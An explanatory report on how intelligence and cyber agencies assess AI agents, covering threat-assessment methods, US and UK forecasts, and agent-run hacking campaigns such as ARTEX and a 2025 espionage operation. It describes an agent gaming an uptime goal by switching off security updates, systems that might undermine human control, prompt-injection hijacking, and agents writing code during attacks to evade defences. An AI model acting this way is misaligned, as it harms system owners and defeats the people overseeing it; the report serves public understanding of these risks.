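# How governments and intelligence agencies assess the risks of AI agents that can act in the world

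## AI agents and the agencies that watch them

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Organisations use agents to sort customer complaints, install software updates and approve purchases, and hackers use them to break into networks. Since late 2025, security and intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain and allied countries have issued a series of public warnings about agents. Some concern attacks already under way, and others concern dangers that may never materialise.

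### What an agent consists of

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), lists the parts of an agent. The main part is a language model, which interprets the situation and picks the next action. The agent also has tools (other programs that the model can operate), outside sources of data, a memory, and a planning process that breaks a goal into steps. Permissions, which the agencies call "privileges", determine what the tools are allowed to access.

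Suppose someone needs to move a dentist's appointment because it clashes with a train. A chatbot writes a polite email for the person to copy and send. An agent opens the calendar, finds the clash, replies to the surgery's last message to ask for another day, and waits. When the surgery offers Thursday at ten, the agent checks that the slot is free, accepts it and updates the calendar. The model chooses each step. It uses the calendar and mailbox as tools, keeps a record in memory that a reply is due, and changes its plan when the reply comes. It can finish the job while its owner is doing something else because it has permission to send mail without asking first.

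An AI agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model responds with text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit, so a person who approved the goal may never see the steps. The model also receives both its owner's instructions and the emails it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

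### Why access matters as much as intelligence

An agent's real-world reach is what it can change outside the conversation. This depends on the tools, credentials, permissions and network access that people have given it, so a model's reach can grow without the model becoming more intelligent.

A model without tools can only produce text, so a person has to act on a wrong or dangerous answer before it does harm.

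Given access to an email account, the same model can write to strangers in the account owner's name, forward private documents and delete messages. It can also get into the owner's other accounts, because many online services send password-reset links by email.

An AI agent with administrator rights on a company network can create accounts, change other people's permissions, install software and erase the logs that would show what happened. If it misunderstands an instruction, it can take the company offline, while a chatbot that made the same mistake would only produce a bad answer.

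The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce. This is slightly too strong, because a more capable model can do more with the same mailbox and may find access that nobody meant to give it. The agencies themselves list misconfigured systems and accidentally inherited roles among the ways an agent ends up with more rights than its task needs. But an organisation can decide what access to grant, whichever model it buys, so the agencies insist on least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Their examples of failure include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

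### Four kinds of harm

The assistant that moved the dentist's appointment could do harm in several quite different ways, which public discussion often runs together.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an agent to cause. For example, an agent's owner might tell it to send fraudulent invoices.

An outsider might hijack, or take over, an agent that someone else deployed for a legitimate purpose. A common method is prompt injection, in which the outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

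An agent can also break rules even when no one intends harm. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart. This is called specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, says this could happen passively, if people stop supervising systems that have become too fast or opaque to follow, or actively, if a system itself undermines their control.

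| Kind of harm | Who intends the harm | Who holds control of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person using the agent | That person |
| Hijacking | An outsider | The outsider, at least in part, while the owner believes nothing has changed |
| Unprompted rule-breaking | Nobody | The owner, who can still correct or stop the agent |
| Loss of control | Possibly nobody | Nobody, reliably |

An investigator may find it hard to tell which row a real case belongs in. If the assistant forwards a contract to a stranger, the log records the same action whether its owner asked for it, a hidden instruction caused it, or the model did it unprompted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly say that the actions of hijacked agents leave records that look legitimate, which delays detection. Yet the right remedy depends on the cause. Arresting the owner makes sense for misuse but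 not for hijacking, where narrower permissions would have helped more. Narrower permissions also limit the damage when a model breaks rules unprompted, but the fault in that case lies in how the developer trained the model or how somebody worded the goal.

### Who does what

Intelligence services assess threats. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and presents their joint view to Congress and the public. In Britain, MI5 deals with threats inside the country, such as terrorism and espionage, while GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and computer networks.

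On 4 October 2026, President Trump put the US Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new body on AI whose members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The director, who answers for the intelligence community's judgement of AI threats, now also has a role in the government's response to them.

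Four cyber agencies advise the people who defend computer systems: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the US Department of Homeland Security, the cyber security arm of the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). CISA is a civilian agency. The other three have closer ties to espionage, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the NSA and ASD collect foreign intelligence as well as giving advice. They can draw on secret knowledge of what attackers are doing, which makes their advice better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

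The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes, collects reports from victims and publishes warnings based on its cases. It also belongs to the US intelligence community, so its work overlaps with that of the services above.

Two younger bodies test AI models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre known until recently as CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The centre then had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

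The same report cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to place three of the centre's senior officials under the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear that political pressure or deference to the industry could soften the centre's findings. Others expect closeness to the president to bring it prominence and perhaps money. Neither group has much evidence yet, because the centre has stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform.

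Agencies other than these two now also have a role in testing. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the president gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury new tasks in the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA is to use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models.

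### What the agencies publish

A threat assessment is an agency's judgement of who or what could cause harm, how, how likely it is and how soon. It may cover threats for which there is still little evidence. In MI5's annual threat update of 16 October 2025, quoted by the House of Lords Library, Director General Sir Ken McCallum raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight. He called these "potential future risks" without estimating their likelihood, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and said that MI5, GCHQ and AISI should be thinking about the matter now.

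Security advisories tell defenders what attackers are doing and how to respond. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes the FBI's warning of 5 December 2026, which reported AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI urged organisations to watch for suspicious network activity and fix known weaknesses. It did not name culprits or specify which American agencies were among the targets. An advisory of this kind is good evidence that attacks are happening, but it gives little indication of how often.

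A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent can do. Testers often reduce the model's safeguards for the test, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A threat assessment separately considers whether anyone wants to use the ability being tested and has the opportunity, so a model can do alarmingly well in a test without an attack being likely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that there were no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive cyber capabilities of generative AI, so two laboratories can test the same model and get results that can't be properly compared.

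None of these documents is binding. The June order is, but only on government departments, which must set up a framework that AI developers can choose whether to join. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a company can legally ignore this advice. According to the House of Lords Library briefing, Britain had no AI-specific legislation at the start of 2026 and regulated AI through existing laws and non-statutory principles.

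### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since the autumn of 2026, many US government documents have called AI "super intelligence", or "SI". The FBI wrote of "SI-enabled" campaigns in its December warning. The change comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA explainer since updated with the new term, gives the order's number as 14434.

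Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, that the order requires executive departments and agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order does not change existing statutes, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the laws that mention AI.

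For now, the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This is broad enough to include an email spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the AI industry, by contrast, usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A reader who took the FBI's phrase in that sense would badly misread its warning, which was about hackers with AI tools.

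The testing centre in the Commerce Department has also changed its name, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was already using the new name on 12 October, and it appears in the centre's own publications, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Uplift" here is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI-driven" means only that the ability comes from AI.

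Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". GAO kept "AI" in the title of its November report. GAO works for Congress, and the federal order applies only to the executive branch.

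## How intelligence agencies judge the threat from AI agents

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Intelligence analysts usually judge a threat by three factors. Capability is the skill and equipment to do harm, intent is the wish to do it, and opportunity is the chance to act, such as an unlocked door or a computer with a known flaw. A neighbour who owns a ladder has the capability to climb through an upstairs window, and he has the opportunity when the family is on holiday, but he is not a threat unless he wants to get in.

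People in different jobs use the same factors. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, a manual for people who clear improvised bombs, combines them into a summary of the devices a team is likely to meet. A columnist for SecurityWeek once worked under rules of engagement that allowed action only against people who showed all three factors, and later applied the same test to hackers. The columnist asks, for example, whether a group has caused this kind of harm before or carried out earlier threats.

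The British government turns the factors into a number, using a method set out in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). For malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, which takes the place of opportunity. They then estimate the percentage chance that a plausible worst case will happen at least once in two years. For storms and accidents, where intent is not a factor, officials look five years ahead and rely on data and modelling.

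### Putting likelihood into words

Analysts express most of their conclusions in words such as "likely". According to *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), a figure such as 55% would look too precise because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The paper comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. PHIA's "probability yardstick" ties each term to a range of percentages. The American ranges come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

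| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK terms (PHIA yardstick) | UK range, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
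| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst who writes "unlikely" may mean a probability of anywhere from 20 to 45%, while a British one means about 25 to 35%. "Realistic possibility" can sound ominous to a British reader who does not know that it means less than an even chance.

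Without a scale for words of probability, readers assign their own numbers. In a CIA survey, analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90%, while policy officials most often took it to mean 80%. Analysts most often took "may" to mean 50%, although many writers use it for much smaller chances.

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids its analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

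The American rules grew partly out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion. NIU, the US intelligence agencies' own university, lists the estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded to the failure in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

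### State hackers, criminals and an agent on its own

If a foreign government gives its hacking unit an AI agent that searches networks for weaknesses, analysts can still use their usual method to judge the threat. They can infer the unit's intent from its past targets and from what spies learn of its orders, and the agent doesn't change either of these. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, calls AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. The agent does increase the unit's capability and, by finding more flaws, its opportunities. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations.

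A criminal who rents an agent is harder to assess because the criminal's own skill is no longer a good guide to capability. Intent is seldom in doubt, since the motive is usually money. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools "as a service", which would help novices. SecurityWeek's question about whether someone has done this before is then less useful, because a person with no record can quickly buy the ability. Analysts can still watch the sellers, who are fewer than the buyers and have reputations to maintain.

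The method is hard to apply when no attacker is behind the agent. One example is the agent in the Five Eyes guidance that switches off security updates. Testers can measure what such an agent can do. Its owner can list its permissions, so its opportunities are easier to establish than a foreign hacker's, apart from any access it has by mistake. But nobody wanted the updates switched off, so there is no human intent to assess.

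Analysts lose a lot of information when they can't rely on intent. When they know what an enemy wants, they know which targets to worry about. Spies can look for orders, payments and messages that reveal a plan, and governments can threaten or bargain with the people behind it. None of this helps with an agent that has misread its goal. Its owner learns what it will do by watching or testing it.

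Harm from AI agents may be harder to predict than storm damage, even though officials could treat it as an accident and use the Cabinet Office's method for storms. Meteorologists have long records to work from, while developers keep replacing their models, so last year's failures may not help predict next year's. Unlike a storm, an agent working towards a goal may also act like a burglar and try a second route when something blocks the first.

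A better substitute for intent is tendency, meaning how often a model takes a harmful action in given circumstances. Testers can measure this by putting the same model in the same situation a thousand times, which analysts cannot do with a foreign general. The results are useful only if the test resembles real use. In 2023, the Cabinet Office had not settled how to judge the threat from AI. It discussed AI among "chronic" risks, which it left out of its scored comparison.

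### The NCSC's forecast of May 2025

The NCSC's assessment of 7 May 2025 uses the British yardstick throughout. It covers only break-ins to computer systems and does not use the word "agent", but one of its judgements applies directly to agents. The NCSC considered advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which is high enough for a power company to prepare for.

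The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, making attacks more frequent and intense. The most significant development was "highly likely" to be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write the code to exploit them. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that delay further. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed as they were, and only a "remote chance" that every defender would have AI to help by then. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which suggests that its other forecasts should be treated as tentative.

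The NCSC says it bases its judgements on a combination of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and openly available material. Readers can see how likely it thought each outcome was, but they have little way to tell why, because it does not cite a particular incident or test for any judgement.

The general direction of the forecast has held up. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC wrote that AI was already beginning to reshape the threat and was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Strictly, "highly likely" is weaker than the "almost certainly" of 2025, but the two sentences make slightly different claims, and the review's tone is more urgent.

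The forecast about automation is harder to score. "To 2027" might mean the beginning of that year or the end, and the NCSC did not define "advanced". If an agent carries out nearly all of an attack while a person approves a few steps, the NCSC and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast failed. Even an undisputed case would not prove that the NCSC misjudged the odds, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Only scoring many forecasts together would show whether events the NCSC calls "unlikely" happen about as often as the yardstick implies.

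In January 2024 the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. This prediction is hard to check because someone would have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI. The agency has since extended its forecasts again, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in November, looks ahead to 2028.

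### The US Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The law requires US intelligence agencies to publish a joint survey of threats each year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) uses information available as of 14 March and deals mainly with the following year. It has a separate section on AI, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI features far more prominently than in the 2024 or 2025 editions.

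Much of the section is about competition. ODNI describes China as the most capable competitor in AI and says that it aims to overtake the United States as global leader by 2030. The section also devotes a paragraph to advanced chips, which companies need to train the largest models at their present speed and scale. ODNI writes that it is essential for people to "maintain control of the machines" and of how AI is used. It adds that "careful human engineering" must reduce the risk of AI autonomy before certain applications come into wide use.

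The AI applications ODNI discusses are mostly military. Its sentence about autonomy follows a list that includes the choice of targets in recent wars, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and the analysis of intelligence. The list includes nothing like an office assistant with access to a mailbox, and ODNI never mentions AI agents. It also does not mention AI in its sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction, although it names "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among the things AI could influence.

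The AI section also contains none of the likelihood terms in ICD 203. ODNI is much more exact elsewhere in the report. It projects, for example, that the number of missiles threatening the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and it writes that Russia, China and other cyber adversaries will "almost certainly" continue their operations. For AI autonomy it gives no probability or date and describes no incident. The passage reads more like a statement of principle than a forecast, so it is hard to test against events.

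Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used stronger language when she presented the report to the Senate on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She presented machines as hostile actors with something like intent, which the written report avoids. "May" is not in the ICD 203 table either, so senators could not tell whether she meant a remote chance or an even one.

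Small differences between the prepared text and Gabbard's spoken remarks also changed the tone. The prepared text, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), warned that large-scale adoption of AI "poses risks", while Gabbard said "serious risks" when she spoke. She also left out the prepared text's mention of China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

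Gabbard used a standard term of probability for cyber attacks, saying that AI would "likely accelerate" the threat. As an example, she cited an August 2025 data extortion operation in which hackers used an AI tool against targets including government bodies, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One described the operation as run by China, but Gabbard did not attribute it to any country in either version of her statement. People misused the tool and chose the victims themselves, so the case supports her forecast about hackers but not her remark about autonomous machines. The FBI and the NCSC also supported the forecast when they both reported AI-assisted campaigns in the autumn.

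The main omission Defense One identified was AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which senior intelligence officials had discussed at length at the equivalent hearing in 2024. The magazine noted that the Trump administration and the Republican party had since dismantled efforts to limit misinformation. Gabbard told the senators that the report followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, so policy had at least influenced its structure, though this does not prove that anyone removed the topic for political reasons.

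The National Interest (2026) was more favorable, giving the report's analysis of cyber threats a strong grade, but criticized the agencies for hedging about the hostile cyber operations then under way.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Three months later, the heads of six cyber agencies gave a far more urgent warning. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June, they told company leaders that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The signatories included Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, and the head of cyber security at the NSA, which belongs to the intelligence community whose March report had left AI out of its cyber section.

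The change partly reflects the documents' different purposes, since the March report surveyed every kind of threat for Congress and the June statement was meant to make company boards act. More capable models may also have contributed. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* cited reports that newer systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos, were significantly better at cyber security work than older ones.

The six officials wrote that models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", but did not say who anticipated this or what the industry expected. They cited no evidence and gave no probability. As in the two earlier assessments, they gave no confidence rating for what they said about AI. It is also unclear whether the timeframe of months refers to the release of more powerful models, their effect on attacks, or both.

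CyberScoop took the officials' statement to mean that hacking abilities then limited to restricted models would be available to the general public within the year. That was a reasonable expectation, since CyberScoop said open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only six to eight months behind the leading companies. But the agencies had not made so precise a forecast, and readers of the article could easily think they had.

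The officials told organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security fixes faster, deal with outdated equipment, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that these measures were "not new", and CyberScoop called the guidance largely the same as it had been for decades. The uncertainty about timing may not matter much to a company deciding what to do, because the measures would be sensible even if the agencies' estimate were wrong by a year or two.

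By early November, the forecast looked right about finding flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. Horne expected such a rise, and said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find on a much larger scale, not from new methods of attack.

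The gap began to close within weeks. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Months" therefore seems about right, though the forecast was vague. The officials had not said how much harm would count as a transformation, so a quieter autumn would not have proved them wrong.

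Even a forecast with a proper likelihood term can lose it when it is reported to the public. In November, Martin reported, the NCSC rated a prediction about AI-powered malware "highly likely", or about 80 to 90%. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) called such malware "likely" to hit British infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the agency's own news release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), said the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and a reader who saw only that headline would think the attacks were certain.

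### Emphasis outside the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes agencies share intelligence, so a joint statement with six signatures does not provide six independent confirmations of its claims. If all six signatories relied on the same test of the same model, an error in that test would affect all their judgments. Governments outside the alliance can provide a check on such shared errors and on the alliance's choice of subjects.

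At least one senior European official emphasized a different threat, the use of AI to influence what people believe. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said the day before Gabbard's hearing that AI had taken "cognitive warfare" to the next level, including in democratic politics. Defense One contrasted her remark with the American report to show that allies still worried about a danger Washington had dropped. Her remark was a politician's line in a conference speech, so it carries less weight than a formal assessment. The Five Eyes chiefs wrote about break-ins, and the American report focused on military and economic advantage. None of them gave much space to agents that cause harm nobody intended. The MI5 speech of October 2025 came closer to that subject.

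### Secrecy and self-interest

Outsiders cannot check most of these warnings, and the agencies have something to gain from them. An agency that describes a growing threat can ask for more money and staff. A government competing with China over technology can use the same threat to argue for helping its own companies and restricting foreign ones. The Iraq estimate shows that secret evidence can be wrong, and that the public may find out only after the government has acted on it.

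The June statement is weak evidence that the agencies want larger budgets, since they used it to ask companies to spend money on their own systems and would gain little from faster software updates. Its political use is clearer. The officials named no country, but Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that their warning underscored how close China was to matching American frontier models. He put the gap at months, "if not now weeks". The Director of National Intelligence now also leads the president's AI body, and so has a reason to prefer assessments that support that body's policies.

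The agencies have good reasons for secrecy. If the NCSC quoted a hacking group's private messages, the group would learn that someone was reading them and change its habits. A detailed account of a new attack could also help others copy it. The agencies release some information in a less revealing form and offer the rest to people with clearance. The Cabinet Office merges its most sensitive risks into groups and publishes only the average score of each group. ODNI offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting".

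Intelligence agencies also have internal checks. ODNI's standards require analysts to describe their sources, consider other explanations and keep policy preferences out of their judgements. An ombuds, an official who hears complaints, can look into claims of political pressure. PHIA (2025) requires British assessments to be independent of political influence and fully referenced, so that auditors can check them. These rules make careless or slanted work riskier for analysts. But the auditors and the ombuds work inside government, so the public has to trust them as well as the analysts.

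The case for secrecy is much stronger for an adversary's intentions than for an AI model's capabilities. Agencies often learn a foreign hacking unit's plans by spying, and publishing them can destroy the source. Evidence of what a model can do comes largely from tests, which a government could describe in general terms without exposing a spy or teaching an attack. The objection to secrecy is therefore stronger when agencies make claims about AI itself, as they did in June, and strongest when the claims concern an agent that nobody is directing, because there is no enemy to tip off. In that case, the obstacles to publication are developers' commercial secrets and the government's own choices, such as the American testing centre's decision to stop publishing its research.

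## Agents as tools of hackers

### What makes an intrusion agent-run

In an agent-run intrusion, an AI agent carries out several consecutive stages of a computer break-in, using the result of each step to choose the next. A person sets the goal and may watch, but does not operate the tools.

Suppose a thief wants to steal a furniture shop's customer records. A chatbot can explain an error message or help write an email to fool the shop's staff, but the thief still has to run every tool, read the results and work out what to try next. An agent does that work once the thief gives it the goal, and continues until it has the records or runs out of things to try. The thief doesn't need to supervise it and can set a second agent on another shop at the same time.

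In some reported cases, hackers used AI more like a chatbot than an agent. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat* quotes an advisory in which the NSA, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned of hackers preparing to attack Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The hackers used "AI-generated exploitation scripts". A model that writes a program for a person to run provides the same kind of help as a chatbot, even if the program is dangerous.

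Most of the agent-run intrusions that agencies reported in late 2026 involved what CISA calls "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools and run it in a loop so that it can act step by step. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five. The best known, ARTEX, was released in July 2026 as free software for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays experts to attack its systems and report the weak points. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of its own and works with models from many companies. Attackers have mostly chosen Chinese models, partly because they are cheap.

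### The stages of an intrusion

Hackers went through much the same stages before AI. The table shows how agents and people now divide the work, though the division varies between attacks.

| Stage | What agents now do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Trace which suppliers and partners could offer a way in | Whom to attack, and what for |
| Reconnaissance (learning what systems the target has) | Most of the searching, often on many targets at once | Whether to move from looking to breaking in |
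| Entry | Pick a weakness, try it and adjust after a failure | Often little, once the attack has begun |
| Spread to other systems | Use the first machine, and any passwords on it, to reach others | In some attacks, whether to use the stolen passwords |
| Theft | Find, sort and copy out the data | What is worth keeping, and whether to sell it, study it or demand a ransom |

Italy's national cybersecurity agency observed attacks in which six agents worked together, Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*. One agent coordinated the others and reviewed their results. The other five gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept access open. The agents took over large numbers of systems within hours, and in some cases wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security tools.

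The Italian agency described the agents as working without human help. This is hard to confirm from a victim's records, which contain the commands that arrived but not whether anyone approved them. Investigators learn more when they can examine the attackers' software. The FBI examined some copies of ARTEX and found that it needs "minimal human interaction" after a person has set the objective. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented by early December. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can supervise an attack for hours without intervening.

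Investigators often have to infer that an agent took part at all. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists general signs of an agent, such as very quick decisions and quick changes to failed requests. A skilled hacker with conventional automated tools could produce some of these signs. ARTEX is easier to identify because it sometimes leaves its name behind.

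### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that it had disrupted a spying operation that used Claude for hacking. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-backed group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in.

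Anthropic could observe the attack unusually well because the hackers' requests went through its own service. It could see what they asked Claude to do and how often they intervened. Anthropic inferred the link to the Chinese state and expressed high confidence in it, but published little of the evidence.

Security specialists doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic's percentage suggested. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had released no technical traces that defenders could check against their own records.

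The percentage also depends on what one counts. If an agent performs a thousand small scans while a person makes one decision about which database to steal, the agent has performed over 99% of the actions. Hackers had automated scanning long before language models existed. Anthropic also reported that the hackers had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

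Some later descriptions dropped these qualifications. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, a blog post by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, says the AI "autonomously orchestrated" the attack and concludes that the adversary no longer needs a human to connect separate pieces of information. People made the main decisions in that operation, so Anthropic's account supports only the narrower claim that an agent can carry out long stretches of a real intrusion. By the end of 2026, that claim no longer depended on Anthropic's account alone, because several governments and companies had investigated other attacks themselves.

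### Two cases from Congress's auditors

The GAO assessment of November 2026 includes two examples from industry reporting. In February 2026, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into several devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In June, investigators found that a hacker had set up a laboratory in which several agents searched security research for new attack methods, tried them against security products and reported the results.

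Neither example clearly shows an agent running an intrusion. GAO describes the February attacker as using generative AI services, which could mean chatbots, and the June agents worked in a test environment. GAO does count agents that carry out several stages of an attack among its "emerging trends", but these two cases better support other claims. The February case suggests that AI can extend the reach of an unskilled attacker, and that a standard precaution would probably have stopped this one. The June case shows hackers using agents to prepare attacks that security products will miss.

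### The reports of autumn 2026

Hackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release. The FBI traced malicious use back to at least August 2026, with targets including banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. In South Korea, thieves used it against financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer, who said the tool was for authorised testing only, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October.

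ARTEX continued to spread after its developer withdrew the software. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages that were visible on the internet at some point between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these pages, so the count indicates how far ARTEX has spread, not the number of attackers.

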